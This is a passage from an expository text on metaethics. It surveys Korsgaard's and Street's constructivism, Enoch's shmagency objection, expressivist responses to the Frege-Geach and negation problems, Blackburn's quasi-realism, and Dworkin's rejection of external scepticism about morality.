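2. Their reasons come from the ways in which they value themselves, which Korsgaard calls practical identities. Camille, for example, values herself as an artist, as a French citizen and as Auguste's lover, and so has obligations to her pupils, her compatriots and Auguste.
3. Camille can question each of these identities and may give it up. But she needs some such identity in order to have any reasons, and she needs one because she is a reflective being. Korsgaard calls this capacity her humanity.
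4. So whenever Camille treats anything as a reason, she is implicitly valuing her own humanity.
5. Other people have the same humanity, so she must value it in them too.

If the argument works, a Mafia member who values his loyalty to the family is committed to valuing his victims, and his life is incoherent whether or not he notices. His mistake does not depend on anyone's opinion, or on a moral fact that exists apart from reasoning.

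The later steps are the most doubtful. A thing's value can depend on a condition that has no value itself, as the value of medicine depends on people falling ill. Camille's reflective nature may likewise make her values possible without being valuable. Even if she must value her own humanity, an egoist will ask why she must value anyone else's. Korsgaard answers that reasons are shareable by their nature, as the words of a language are. We can hardly hear someone call out in a language we know and treat it as mere noise. That shows that we understand other people's reasons, but not that we must act on them, since a torturer can understand his victim's reasons and still ignore them.

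### Enoch's "shmagency" objection

Korsgaard supports her argument by claiming that some things have built-in standards. A house has to provide shelter, since that is what a house is for, and a builder who asks why his houses should keep out the rain does not understand what a house is. She thinks action has built-in standards too, so that someone who is not trying to govern herself by principles that could hold for everyone is not acting at all.

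This seems to make wrongdoing impossible. If following moral principles is part of what it is to act, then a person who deceives her friend has not acted. Korsgaard replies that a defective action is still an action, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. On her view, the deceiver is trying to govern herself and doing it badly. But a cheerful and well-organised swindler may not be failing at anything he is trying to do.

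Enoch objects that Korsgaard has shown only what someone must do to count as an agent. A person could reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who is just like an agent except that he lacks the aim Korsgaard says is essential to agency. Enoch compares him to someone at a chessboard. Trying to checkmate the opponent is part of playing chess, but that gives her a reason to try only if she has a reason to play. She may prefer to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern. If agency is like chess, its rules give us reasons only if we have a reason to be agents.

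Defenders of Korsgaard's approach reply that we can stop playing chess but cannot stop being agents. Someone who asks whether he has a reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons, which is what agents do, so he cannot ask the question from outside agency. Enoch answers that being unable to escape an activity does not give us a reason to do it well. A prisoner forced to play chess every day may still have no reason to care about winning.

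The reply has more force than this example suggests, because the prisoner can step back from chess and ask what else matters to him, whereas the shmagent has no other standpoint from which to ask. So Enoch's question may well be empty when he asks it about reasoning in general. But the less a standard demands, the more plausible it is that nobody can escape it. Perhaps nobody can act without taking some means to some end, but it is much less plausible that anyone who acts must respect humanity.

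### Street and the coherent Caligula

Street is a constructivist who accepts that modest conclusion. She thinks some rules are part of what it is to value anything. If a woman says she has every reason to catch the noon train, and knows she must leave now to catch it, but sees no reason to leave, then she does not really think she has reason to catch it. Beyond such rules, a person has reason to do whatever follows from the values she starts with, together with the non-moral facts.

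On this view, a man who values his children's happiness may be wrong about what makes them happy, and may not notice that his ambition conflicts with it. He can be wrong about his reasons, as the chess experts were about the bishops. But the values he would still hold after correcting all such errors could not be mistaken, since nothing further could make them so.

The test case is named after the Roman emperor Caligula, whom ancient writers describe as a sadist. The hypothetical Caligula cares above all about making other people suffer, has perfectly coherent values, and knows all the non-moral facts. Street accepts that he has reason to torture people for fun and has made no mistake. Korsgaard denies that he could be coherent, because valuing anything commits him to valuing humanity. Many philosophers disagree with both and think that he could be perfectly coherent and still be wrong, and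 that a theory that cannot account for this must be false.

Street replies that no real person comes close to meeting the conditions, and that the historical Caligula certainly did not. Actual sadists usually also want things that their cruelty deprives them of, such as love or admiration. She adds that a being who wanted only suffering would be so alien that our ordinary reactions may not be a good guide to his reasons. And his having reason to torture gives us no reason to let him, since our own values give us reason to stop him.

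These answers make the conclusion easier to accept, but they do not remove the objection. If a fully informed and coherent Caligula tortures a child, Street can condemn him, fight him, and say that he acts against her values and those of almost everyone alive, but she cannot say that the child's pain gives him a reason to stop. The theory also seems to give the wrong answer when a person merely lacks a value. It implies that a man has no reason to pull a drowning child from a pond if nothing he cares about would lead him to do it, even if he would lose nothing by it.

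Other constructivists try to rule Caligula out without Korsgaard's argument. The philosopher James Lenman holds that people work out moral justification together as a community, so a community that tolerated Caligula would have failed politically, even if he had reasoned without error. This explains what has gone wrong in such a society, but it does not give Caligula a reason to heed moral criticism.

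Street later looked for a firmer basis for ethics. She suggested that it could be objective if every agent faces the same problem and morality is the best solution to it. Anyone who values anything can lose it, so every agent faces the problem of attachment and loss. Drawing on Buddhist thought, Street proposed that a person can escape this problem by identifying with awareness as such instead of with her own limited point of view. From that standpoint, nobody's suffering matters less than her own, which leads to an ethics of compassion. If Street is right, even Caligula has a reason to change, because he too will lose whatever he loves. But he may prefer to keep his attachments and accept the losses. Critics also doubt that a person can take up such an impersonal standpoint without becoming estranged from the people and projects she values.

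## Expressivism: moral claims as attitudes that can be called true

Expressivists think that a person who judges cruelty wrong is taking a stand against cruelty rather than trying to describe something, so her judgement doesn't have to match any fact. Realists, relativists, constructivists and error theorists all assume that moral claims are attempts at description, though they disagree about what, if anything, makes them true. Expressivists have to explain why people reason about right and wrong, contradict one another and speak of moral truth, as we would expect if moral claims were descriptions.

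### Ayer on stealing

Like other logical positivists, A. J. Ayer held, roughly, that a sentence says something about the world only if observation could count for or against it. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he considered definitions that would let moral sentences pass this test. If "right" meant "generally approved of", a survey could establish what is right. But people can say without contradiction that some generally approved things are not right. A man can also admit that he sometimes approves of what is wrong, so "right" does not mean "approved of by me". Ayer also rejected the utilitarian definition of "right" as "producing the most happiness", because people can say without contradiction that it is sometimes wrong to do what produces the most happiness.

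Moore had drawn a similar conclusion about "good" and inferred that goodness is a property that natural science does not study. Ayer thought this left moral claims untestable, because people's intuitions conflict and nobody has a way to decide between them. He concluded that "wrong" does not stand for a property. "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money, and "wrongly" expresses horror, as a tone of voice could. He added that moral words prompt people to act. "It is your duty to tell the truth" is close to a command, while "It is good to tell the truth" is more like a suggestion.

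On Ayer's account, "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval the way a yawn expresses boredom, whereas "I disapprove of stealing" reports it. This difference protects him from a standard objection to subjectivism. If "Stealing is wrong" reported my disapproval, I would be right about stealing whenever I was honest about my feelings. On Ayer's theory, my feelings cannot make the judgement true, because moral judgements are neither true nor false.

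However, Ayer's theory leaves little room for moral argument. Moore thought it obvious that someone who calls thrift a virtue disagrees with someone who calls it a vice. Ayer replied that people never really argue about values, only about facts such as what somebody intended or what an action will lead to. They hope that agreement on the facts will produce agreement in attitude. If it doesn't, they say that their opponent has a warped moral sense, which Ayer regarded as mere abuse.

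This describes many quarrels fairly well, but Ayer was too quick to conclude that no disagreement is left once the facts are settled. A couple who want to spend the same evening in different places disagree, even if each knows exactly what the other wants. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson argued that attitudes, like beliefs, can conflict, and later expressivists built on that idea.

### Tormenting the cat

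The British philosopher Peter Geach raised the best-known objection to theories like Ayer's. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, imagines a father reasoning about his children. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

1. Tormenting the cat is bad.
2. If tormenting the cat is bad, getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.
3. So getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.

The father condemns tormenting the cat when he asserts the opening premise, but he condemns nothing when he asserts the "if" premise. A man who sees nothing wrong with tormenting cats could accept the "if" premise too, because he thinks whatever is bad to do is bad to make a child do. So if "bad" gets its meaning from the act of condemning, it can't have that meaning after "if". The argument would then be invalid, like "Barclays is a bank, and a bank is the edge of a river, so Barclays is the edge of a river".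 But the father's argument is plainly valid, so "bad" must mean the same thing throughout.

Geach credited the point to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who noticed that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. Philosophers therefore call this the Frege-Geach problem, though John Searle raised it independently. Schroeder (2008) explains in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* that the problem also arises outside arguments, because moral words behave like descriptive words in every kind of sentence. We can wonder whether something is bad, hope that it isn't, or say that it used to be, just as we can with "green".

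The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who compared moral sentences to commands, replied that everybody has to explain how words work inside longer sentences. Someone who says "This is not green" does not call the thing green, yet "green" keeps its usual meaning, because "not" changes the meaning of the whole sentence in a regular way. Hare thought that "if" and "not" could change the meaning of condemnations just as regularly. Commands partly support this, since "Get me one" keeps its meaning in "If there's beer in the fridge, get me one". But Woods points out in *The Frege-Geach Problem* that a command makes sense only in the second half of such a sentence. We can't say "If get me a beer, there's beer", whereas "Tormenting the cat is bad" fits in either half.

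In the 1980s Simon Blackburn offered the kind of answer Hare had shown expressivists need. He proposed that the "if" premise expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of tormenting the cat without disapproving of getting your brother to do it. A father who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion then has the combination he disapproves of.

Mark van Roojen showed in 1996 that this explanation counts some invalid arguments as valid. Suppose we replace the "if" premise with "It is wrong to disapprove of tormenting the cat without disapproving of getting your brother to do it." On Blackburn's account, this sentence expresses the same attitude as the original premise, so the new argument should also be valid, but it isn't. A father who accepts the new premises and still thinks it fine to recruit the little brother is doing something he considers wrong, like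 a thief who believes that theft is wrong, but he is not contradicting himself. To explain why the original argument is valid, expressivists need attitudes that are inconsistent with each other in the way contradictory beliefs are.

### Gibbard's plans

Allan Gibbard, an American philosopher, thinks that plans clash in this way. Schroeter and Schroeter illustrate this in *Is Gibbard a Realist?* with a man wondering whether to court a woman. While he is undecided, he can consistently choose either option. Once he decides to court her, it would be inconsistent for him to also intend not to, much as it would be inconsistent to believe both that she is at home and that she is out.

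Gibbard (2007) argues in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* that thinking you ought to do something is, roughly, planning to do it. People also make something like plans for their feelings. If you take the slice of cake I was hoping for, I may briefly resent you, then reflect that you had as much right to it as I did. Judging my resentment unwarranted is like planning not to resent you, although I can't simply choose what to feel. Gibbard uses this idea to distinguish wrong acts from foolish ones. To think an act wrong is to think that it warrants guilt in the person who did it and resentment in others.

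Gibbard's theory lets us check the father's argument by calculation. A complete plan either permits or forbids each act, so with two acts there are four possible plans.

| Plan | Tormenting the cat | Getting your brother to do it | Does "Tormenting the cat is bad" rule it out? | Does the "if" premise rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Forbids | Forbids | No | No |
| B | Forbids | Permits | No | Yes |
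| C | Permits | Forbids | Yes | No |
| D | Permits | Permits | Yes | No |

Only plan A is consistent with both premises, and it forbids getting your brother to torment the cat. Someone who accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion has ruled out every plan, which leaves her no consistent way to act.

The calculation also shows how "bad" can mean the same thing in both premises. "Tormenting the cat is bad" divides the plans into those that forbid tormenting it (A and B) and those that permit it (C and D). A father who asserts the sentence by itself rules out C and D. When he puts it after "if", it divides the plans in the same way, but he rules out only B, and he can do that without condemning anything. Van Roojen's altered argument correctly comes out invalid, because a premise about which attitudes it is wrong to have rules out plans that permit those attitudes but does not rule out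 B, which is about what to do to the cat.

To handle sentences that mix morality with facts, Gibbard pairs each plan with a way the world might be. Someone who accepts "If cats feel pain, tormenting them is bad" rules out only the pairs in which cats feel pain and the plan permits tormenting them. If they then learn that cats do feel pain, they also rule out the pairs in which cats don't, which leaves only plans that forbid tormenting them. This explains how a discovery about cats can properly change someone's moral view, even though no fact about cats amounts to a moral judgement.

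Gibbard thinks his theory also removes what Mackie found strange about morality. A complete biological account of a woman who helps a stranger would include her deciding that she ought to help, but it would not include any fact that she was right. It would also explain why she asked what she ought to do. Humans have to act, and they have evolved feelings such as guilt and resentment that language helps them control, so they cannot avoid asking what to do and how to feel. They can ask these ordinary questions without supposing that the questions are about mysterious objects. Enoch would reply that when the woman asks what she has reason to do, she takes the question to have an answer before she decides. Gibbard can accept her question, because he has an account of what it is to think that one has a reason, but he denies that explaining her thinking must begin with reasons that exist apart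 from it.

### Three places for "not"

The plan calculation assumes that we know what state of mind a person is in when she rules out plans. That state is harder to explain than it seems, especially for sentences containing "not". Nicholas Unwin (1999) observed in *Quasi-realism, negation and the Frege-Geach problem* that there are three ways to negate a sentence about what someone thinks is wrong, but only two ways to negate a sentence about what he disapproves of. The table applies this to a man named Jon, and its last column gives an alternative analysis by Mark Schroeder.

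| What Jon thinks | In terms of disapproval | In terms of "being for" |
|---|---|---|
| He thinks that stealing is wrong | He disapproves of stealing | He is for blaming people for stealing |
| He does not think that stealing is wrong | He does not disapprove of stealing | He is not for blaming people for stealing |
| He thinks that stealing is not wrong | ? | He is for not blaming people for stealing |
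| He thinks that not stealing is wrong | He disapproves of not stealing | He is for blaming people for not stealing |

The missing entry matters because having no opinion about stealing is different from thinking that it is permissible. A baby, for example, thinks neither that stealing is wrong nor that it is permissible.

Schroeder shows that expressivists cannot explain the thought that stealing is not wrong as disapproval of something else. Take whistling as an example. "Whistling is not wrong" contradicts "Whistling is wrong", so it would have to express disapproval of something incompatible with whistling, such as keeping silent. "Not whistling is not wrong" would have to express disapproval of something incompatible with not whistling, which can only be some form of whistling. Nobody can keep silent and whistle at once, so the two sentences would express disapproval of incompatible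 things and would contradict each other. But they are consistent, since most people think that whistling is optional.

Most expressivists therefore introduce another attitude, tolerance, which someone has towards whatever she thinks is not wrong. In Gibbard's version, to think an act okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it, so someone can think several options equally good and just pick one. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, objects that such answers assume what needs explaining. "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" conflict because they express the same attitude, belief, towards contradictory contents. Tolerance and disapproval are different attitudes towards the same thing, so expressivists need to explain why they conflict, not just stipulate that they do. The same difficulty arises for "and", "everything" and the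 past tense, so expressivists may end up with thousands of attitudes whose only known feature is that they conflict when the sentences expressing them are inconsistent.

Schroeder instead uses one attitude, which he calls being for, and analyses thinking something wrong as being for blaming people for it. This provides a third place for "not". Being for blaming and being for not blaming conflict because nobody can both blame and not blame someone for the same act. But "Stealing is wrong or grass is green" has to express a single state of mind, so Schroeder finds that he must analyse ordinary beliefs as being for something too. Believing that grass is green becomes being for proceeding as if grass were green. Even then, his theory has trouble with words such as "might" and "must". He developed it partly to show how much expressivists would have to accept, and few people will want to reinterpret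 all ordinary beliefs in order to explain moral ones.

Woods thinks expressivists can resist Schroeder's demand, because approving and disapproving of the same act seem to clash by their nature, and nobody has given a compelling explanation of why contradictory beliefs clash either. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* traces the difficulty to a hidden "all" or "some" in words like "forbidden" and "permitted". Moving "not" changes the meaning, just as "Not all swans are white" differs from "All swans are not white", and that difference has nothing to do with a theory of colour. On this view, the problem does not arise for "good", at least in some of its uses.

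Hybrid expressivists avoid much of the difficulty by holding that a moral sentence expresses a belief as well as an attitude. For example, a speaker who calls an act wrong may express the belief that it violates someone's rights, together with disapproval of acts that do. The content of that belief can then follow "if" or "not" like the content of any other. But a utilitarian who calls the act wrong may express a different belief, that it fails to maximise happiness. If someone who cares only about rights calls the same act "not wrong", the two beliefs do not contradict each other. Contextualists face the same problem of lost disagreement, and hybrid expressivists have to rely on the conflict between the speakers' attitudes to solve it.

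Gibbard's calculation refutes the claim that expressivists cannot explain moral arguments at all. But expressivists have not yet dealt with most of the constructions that linguists study, including "wonders whether" and "is ecstatic that". This remains a weakness of expressivism, because the descriptive theory handles all of them without special effort.

### Blackburn's quasi-realism

Enoch's tests suggest most of us believe that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Supposing expressivists can explain moral reasoning, they still seem unable to say this. Blackburn argues that they can say it and mean it. He calls his project quasi-realism because it starts with attitudes and tries to justify talking as realists do.

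Blackburn treats "Slavery would be wrong even if we all approved of it" as a moral judgement about slavery. Someone who denied it would be saying that general approval could make slavery acceptable, and so giving more weight to onlookers' opinions than to what happens to the slaves. Most of us find that attitude appalling, and we express our rejection of it by saying that slavery's wrongness does not depend on what we think.

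Gibbard's talk of plans makes this easier to see. A woman who expects to drink at a party gives her car keys to a friend and tells him not to return them, however sober she claims to feel. She is planning for a situation in which she will want to drive, and her plan makes no exception for that desire. In the same way, a person can be against slavery in every situation, including one in which she has grown up approving of it.

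This gives quasi-realists an advantage over theories that define "wrong" by the speaker's actual responses. Those theories imply that the cruelty-loving islanders are saying something true when they say "Cruelty isn't wrong". A quasi-realist can call the islanders' claim false, because calling it true would mean endorsing cruelty.

An expressivist can call moral claims true because she accepts a minimal theory of truth. On this theory, "It is true that stealing is wrong" adds nothing of substance to "Stealing is wrong", so anyone who sincerely says one can say the other. Geach himself noted that "it is true that" makes hardly any difference to the sentence that follows it. The word "true" is still useful because it lets us say "What the policeman said is true" without repeating what he said, or even knowing it.

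In the 1990s some philosophers hoped that minimal truth would also solve the Frege-Geach problem, since sentences that can be true can appear in valid arguments. The philosopher James Dreier showed why it can't. Suppose we greet Bob by saying "Bob is hiyo", a phrase with no other use. The minimal theory lets us say that "Bob is hiyo" is true if and only if Bob is hiyo, but we still wouldn't understand "If Bob is hiyo, he's in Princeton." The rule for "true" helps only if we already know what the sentence means when nobody is using it to greet Bob. Expressivists therefore have to explain how moral sentences work after "if" before they can call them true.

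Many realists feel that Blackburn has changed the subject, because he treats their claim about the status of morality as one more moral opinion. Critics add that if he is right, most people who write about the independence of moral facts, including most metaethicists, have misunderstood their own words. Blackburn can reply that he agrees that the wrongness of slavery does not vary with opinion, and that a realist who thinks it also has some further standing in reality needs to explain what that would add. Kramer (2017), in *There's Nothing Quasi About Quasi-Realism*, thinks, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin did, that moral realism should involve only a moral claim to independence, but he separates this view from expressivism.

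### Whether my deepest values could be wrong

Realists can easily explain the thought that they might be mistaken, since their beliefs might not match the moral facts. Blackburn explains it without mentioning such facts. When a man who eats meat says "I might be wrong about this", he is worried that he would change his mind if his outlook improved, for example if he learned more about pigs or imagined their lives more vividly.

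Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, accepts that Blackburn's account covers most moral doubts but argues that it fails for the deepest ones. A moral belief is stable if the person who holds it would keep it through every change that she would count as an improvement. If my neighbour has a stable contempt for foreigners, I can still say that he is wrong, because I reject his contempt. But when I ask whether one of my own stable beliefs is wrong, on Blackburn's account I am asking whether an improvement would lead me to give it up, and none would. It seems to follow, implausibly, that I can know in advance that my stable beliefs are correct, while everyone else's may be mistaken.

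One reply is that a change may be an improvement even if I would not count it as one. My neighbour thinks that meeting more foreigners would only make people soft, and this idea of improvement is part of what is wrong with him. I can worry that my standards are also so poor that I would resist the changes I need. This reply works well as long as I have some doubt about my standards. It is less clear what a quasi-realist could be worrying about if she had no such doubt, because when she calls a change an improvement she is expressing the standards in question. Michael Ridge also defends quasi-realism against Egan in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015).

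*Gibbardian Humility* (2014) tries to weaken the charge that quasi-realists are smug by examining the vice of smugness. Smug people do not listen, and they dismiss criticism without thinking about it. A quasi-realist can condemn this behaviour and avoid it. That answers the accusation about character, but Egan's main point is about what a quasi-realist can coherently think. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, themselves expressivists, have argued that quasi-realists need not accommodate every such thought.

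A realist can say "Even after every improvement I would accept, I might be wrong", but she has no way to act on this doubt, since any investigation would rely on the standards she is doubting. The remaining difference between her and the quasi-realist is therefore small in practice. But it is still a difference, and quasi-realists aim to recover everything that ordinary people can sensibly say.

### What still separates expressivists from realists

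Minimal theories can cover facts as well as truth. If "It is a fact that stealing is wrong" means no more than "Stealing is wrong", expressivists can believe in moral facts. They can treat moral properties, knowledge and beliefs the same way. An expressivist may then say everything a realist says, including that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. The more of the realist's claims quasi-realists can make, the harder it is to say what the two disagree about. Dreier named this the problem of creeping minimalism in 2004.

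Dreier's answer is to compare how each side explains what it is to hold a moral belief. Suppose Mia believes that cruelty is wrong. A realist will say that she thinks of cruelty as having the property of wrongness, as she might think of a cat as having stripes. An expressivist will say that she is against cruelty, or plans to avoid it and to resent those who practise it. Both agree with Mia that cruelty is wrong, but only the realist uses its wrongness to explain what she thinks. Harman had asked whether moral facts help to explain why people come to hold moral beliefs, whereas Dreier asks whether they help to explain what it is to hold one.

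Error theorists complicate Dreier's test. People once believed that certain women were witches, though there were no witches to explain those beliefs. Error theorists think that moral beliefs are like this. They leave wrongness out of their explanations because they think it doesn't exist, yet they are not expressivists. They seem to differ from expressivists in thinking that Mia *represents* cruelty as having a certain property. But a thorough minimalist may say that "Mia represents cruelty as wrong" also means no more than "Mia believes that cruelty is wrong". Dreier's test therefore has to specify which explanations count without using words that minimalists can reinterpret in this way. Simpson (2017), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, judges Dreier's answer almost correct and offers a repaired version.

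An expressivist could avoid the problem by rejecting minimalism. McPherson (2022), in *Expressivism without Minimalism*, argues that this has fewer drawbacks than people think. Such an expressivist would have to explain why ordinary speakers call moral claims true and treat them as beliefs, perhaps by saying that they are making an understandable mistake. But she would no longer find it hard to say how she differs from a realist.

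The distinction between realism and quasi-realism also faces a challenge from the realist side. Some realists identify wrongness with a natural property, and critics accuse them of relativism, because people who use "wrong" for different properties could all be speaking truly. Streumer (2025) argues in *Quasi-Realism for Realists* that these realists can answer by borrowing quasi-realist arguments, and suggests that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. If Streumer is right, the choice between them will make little difference to what people say about right and wrong. It may still matter to someone who wants to know how human thought fits into the natural world, the question that led Gibbard to his theory.

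### Street's objection

Street accepts that quasi-realists can say that cruelty is wrong independently of our attitudes, but she thinks they then face the problem she raised for realists. Quasi-realists are naturalists, so they agree that natural selection helped shape our values. Street concludes that unless they give up the claim that some things are valuable whatever we think, they too must explain how our evolved values are related to those independent truths.

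A quasi-realist could answer as Enoch does, by starting from the premise that survival is good, but any realist can do the same, so quasi-realism would have no advantage. In *Sharon Street on The Independent Normative Truth as such*, Blackburn instead denies that quasi-realists are as badly placed as the extreme, sceptical kind of realist he calls Cartesian, after Descartes, who tried to doubt everything at once. Quasi-realists say that the wrongness of particular things, such as cruelty, does not depend on us, but they need not believe in a separate realm of truth that all our values might have missed. Blackburn also argues that Street's paper is less about quasi-realism than about constraints she would place on any moral philosophy.

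This reply is stronger for an expressivist than for a non-naturalist. The non-naturalist explains moral belief as a relation between a person's mind and something outside it, so we can ask how the two came to be connected. The expressivist has no such connection to explain, because she takes a moral belief to be a stance towards something such as cruelty or slavery, and evolution can explain how people came to take stances.

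But suppose one of Street's lions adopts Blackburn's quasi-realism. He says that cub-killing is good, that it would be good whatever lions thought, and that humans are mistaken about it. A human quasi-realist says the lion is wrong, and her view entitles her to say so. If someone asks why evolution gave her species the better values, she can answer that humans are fortunate to care about cubs. But that is also a moral judgement, and the lion can likewise say that he is fortunate to approve of killing them.

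## Views that deny the question can be asked from outside morality

Blackburn treats "Slavery would be wrong even if we all approved of it" as another moral judgement about slavery. In *Objectivity and Truth* (1996), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reads such sentences the same way, though he rejects expressivism. He also thinks any intelligible claim about whether morality is objective is itself a moral claim, so nobody can judge from outside morality that all of it is subjective.

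### Dworkin on the view from outside

Dworkin calls philosophers Archimedean if they try to judge a whole body of belief from a standpoint that doesn't depend on any of those beliefs. The name comes from Archimedes, who said he could move the Earth if he had a firm place to stand. Dworkin mainly argues against people who agree that genocide is wrong but deny that it is *really* wrong, or that its wrongness is "out there". The position is attractive because it seems to let people condemn genocide without claiming that their morality is better than anyone else's.

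Dworkin imagines a speaker who says that abortion is wrong and then adds several remarks that philosophers usually classify as metaethical. He argues that each remark can naturally be read as repeating or extending the speaker's moral opinion.

| What the speaker adds | Dworkin's reading |
|---|---|
| "That is true" | An impatient way of repeating that abortion is wrong |
| "I know it" | I have compelling reasons to think so |
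| "It is objectively wrong" | Its wrongness does not depend on anyone's reactions or tastes |
| "It is universally wrong" | It is wrong for everyone, in every culture |
| "It is absolutely wrong" | Nothing ever outweighs its wrongness, not even a threat to the mother's life |
| "Its wrongness is a fact in an independent realm" | An inflated way of saying that it would be wrong even if nobody thought so |

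If these readings are right, a sceptic who rejects the remarks is taking part in the moral argument. For example, if he rejects the claim that abortion is wrong even where people approve of it, he implies that there is no moral objection to abortion in a society that approves of it. Many people would dispute that on moral grounds.

Dworkin asks sceptics who say they reject only some bad metaphysics what that metaphysics is. It might be a belief in special particles, which Dworkin calls "morons", that carry rightness and wrongness and act on the human nervous system. But nobody who condemns abortion believes in such particles. Asked for reasons, they talk about the killing of an innocent human being. The sceptic might instead mean that wrongness consists in how normal people react. He then has to say whether genocide would be wrong if normal people did not mind it, which is a moral question.

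Dworkin also thinks that Blackburn's theory "swallows itself", because if "Moral facts are part of reality" only expresses another attitude, Blackburn can't accuse the realist of a mistake. However, expressivists and realists also disagree about what state of mind someone is in when she condemns abortion. Two people could agree about every moral question, including what would be wrong if opinions changed, and still disagree about her state of mind. Dreier used this difference to separate quasi-realists from realists, and it is not obviously a moral one.

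Dworkin does not object to moral doubt that starts from a moral conviction. Some people deny that sexual acts are right or wrong in themselves because they think only suffering is bad in itself. Others say that morality is empty if there is no God, because they assume that only a divine will could create duties. Others say that nobody does wrong if physical causes determine all our actions, usually because they think it is unfair to blame people for what they could not help. None of these people can doubt every moral claim, because their doubts depend on one. Dworkin concludes that any argument that defeats morality must itself be a moral argument.

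### Whether the error theorist thinks everything is permitted

Suppose doctors have found a serious abnormality in a foetus. One person says that abortion is forbidden, another that it is required, and a third that it is permitted but not required. A fourth says all three are mistaken because there are no moral properties. Dworkin argues that the fourth person is no more neutral than the third. Their views have the same implications for action, he argues, since both think it is a mistake to demand or oppose the abortion on moral grounds.

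He is right that the fourth person is not neutral, because she contradicts the other three. But she does not agree with the third about what to do. The third person thinks it would be wrong to stop the woman from having an abortion, and the fourth thinks this claim is untrue too.

Paul Bloomfield, in *Archimedeanism and Why Metaethics Matters*, argues that Dworkin makes a logical mistake. On Bloomfield's reading, Dworkin reasons from "There is no right answer to whether slavery is wicked" to "It is false that slavery is wicked", and from there to "Slavery is not wicked". But if there is no right answer, it is equally false that slavery is not wicked, and the same reasoning would prove that slavery is wicked. Bloomfield also reports Harman's comparison of wickedness with witchcraft. Someone who says that Agnes is not a wicked witch, because there are no witches, is not calling her a good witch.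 In the same way, an error theorist can say that slavery is not wicked without saying that it is morally acceptable.

In a weaker sense, "permitted" means only "not forbidden". If nothing is morally forbidden, everything is permitted in that sense. On an island without laws, for example, theft is legally permitted in the weaker sense, but no law gives a thief the right to keep what he takes. An error theorist has to accept that morality likewise forbids nothing and grants no rights, so she cannot truthfully tell a torturer that he is doing wrong.

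Dworkin describes Mackie as a sceptic who gave up any claim to neutrality and concluded that ordinary morality is false. But Bloomfield quotes Mackie calling first-order and second-order moral views "not merely distinct but completely independent". This is hard to reconcile with Dworkin's description and fits better with Berker's view that Mackie rejected only *objective* values.

To answer a thoroughgoing error theorist, Dworkin needs to show that no argument from outside morality could refute morality as a whole. He asks readers to choose between believing that humans have a fallible ability to judge moral questions, perhaps unconnected to their other mental powers, and believing that there is no moral objection to torturing a young child for fun in front of its mother. He finds the first much easier to believe, and thinks any argument for scepticism would have to be more convincing than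 the belief it would require us to give up.

Dworkin also argues that sceptics apply the wrong tests to moral claims. If millions of people reported seeing unicorns but disagreed wildly about their size and shape, we would doubt all the reports, because real unicorns would have caused more similar ones. Harman's demand that facts help explain our beliefs about them makes sense for unicorns for the same reason. But people who make moral claims do not suppose that wrongness acts on their senses, so he thinks neither disagreement nor failing to meet Harman's demand should worry them.

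This protects moral beliefs, but it could also protect beliefs that deserve less respect. Dworkin excludes astrology because astrologers make causal claims, which scientists can test. But the members of a sect might believe that everyone is born with a spiritual rank that has no effects and that only they can discern. Their belief involves no causal claims, and they may be unable to doubt it, but few outsiders would take that as a reason to think the ranks exist. Dworkin can say that we have good moral reasons to condemn slavery and no good reasons to believe in the ranks, but the members would disagree and cite their own reasons.

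### No right answer and not knowing the answer

Dworkin argues that when a moral argument reaches a stalemate, the modest conclusion is that we do not know the answer. People often conclude instead that there is no right answer, as if that were the modest view. Someone who finds the arguments about abortion evenly balanced is entitled to be uncertain, but she needs a further reason to think that there is no right answer.

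He illustrates this with artists. He thinks that Picasso was a greater artist than Braque, but that Picasso and Beethoven were neither exactly equal nor one greater than the other, because artists respond to the traditions they work in and only rough comparisons are possible between traditions. That is a claim about art, and other people may reject it.

The difference between uncertainty and indeterminacy can affect what people do. The Catholic Church argues that people who are unsure whether a foetus is a person should oppose abortion, because abortion would be terrible if the foetus were one. That argument has some force for someone who is uncertain but none for someone convinced that the question has no answer. An anti-realist who appeals to moral disagreement therefore has to explain why disagreement supports more than uncertainty.

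### Bloomfield's test of neutrality

Bloomfield thinks that Dworkin makes it too easy to classify a claim as moral, since a sentence may be a moral claim in one conversation and not in another. He proposes instead that a metaethical claim is neutral about a moral claim if accepting or rejecting one is consistent with accepting or rejecting the other. For example, the metaethical claim that there are no mind-independent moral properties is neutral about abortion, because both people who accept it and people who reject it can consistently condemn or defend abortion.

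He adapts Rawls's veil of ignorance to make the same point. If people forgot all their opinions about right and wrong, a religious believer could still argue with an atheist about whether moral truth comes from God.

Some metaethical theories fail Bloomfield's test of neutrality. Error theory fails because "Nothing is right or wrong" is inconsistent with "Abortion is wrong", and Bloomfield allows that some metaethical positions may rule out some moral ones. A theory can also be neutral about one moral claim and not another. A relativist who defines "wrong" as "condemned by the society in question" can hold either view of abortion, depending on the society, but she cannot say that slavery was wrong in a society that approved of it. Dworkin is therefore right that many claims about objectivity have moral consequences, but it does not follow that they are only moral claims.

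Dworkin's thesis that nobody can judge morality from outside is itself hard to classify, because it does not seem to tell anyone how to live. If it is a non-moral claim about morality, then at least one such claim is possible, and Bloomfield argues that Dworkin has refuted himself. Dworkin could answer that his thesis is about what certain sentences mean. But then philosophers can make non-moral claims about moral language, and expressivists can say that their theory is one of them.

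### Parfit and Scanlon on truth without metaphysics

Dworkin considers himself a realist because he thinks it is true that genocide is wrong, whatever anyone thinks. Parfit and Scanlon also combine realism with the view that moral truth needs no metaphysical support. In *Against Quietist Normative Realism* (2010), Tristram McPherson calls such views quietist because they are meant to silence questions about what moral facts are made of and where they fit in the universe.

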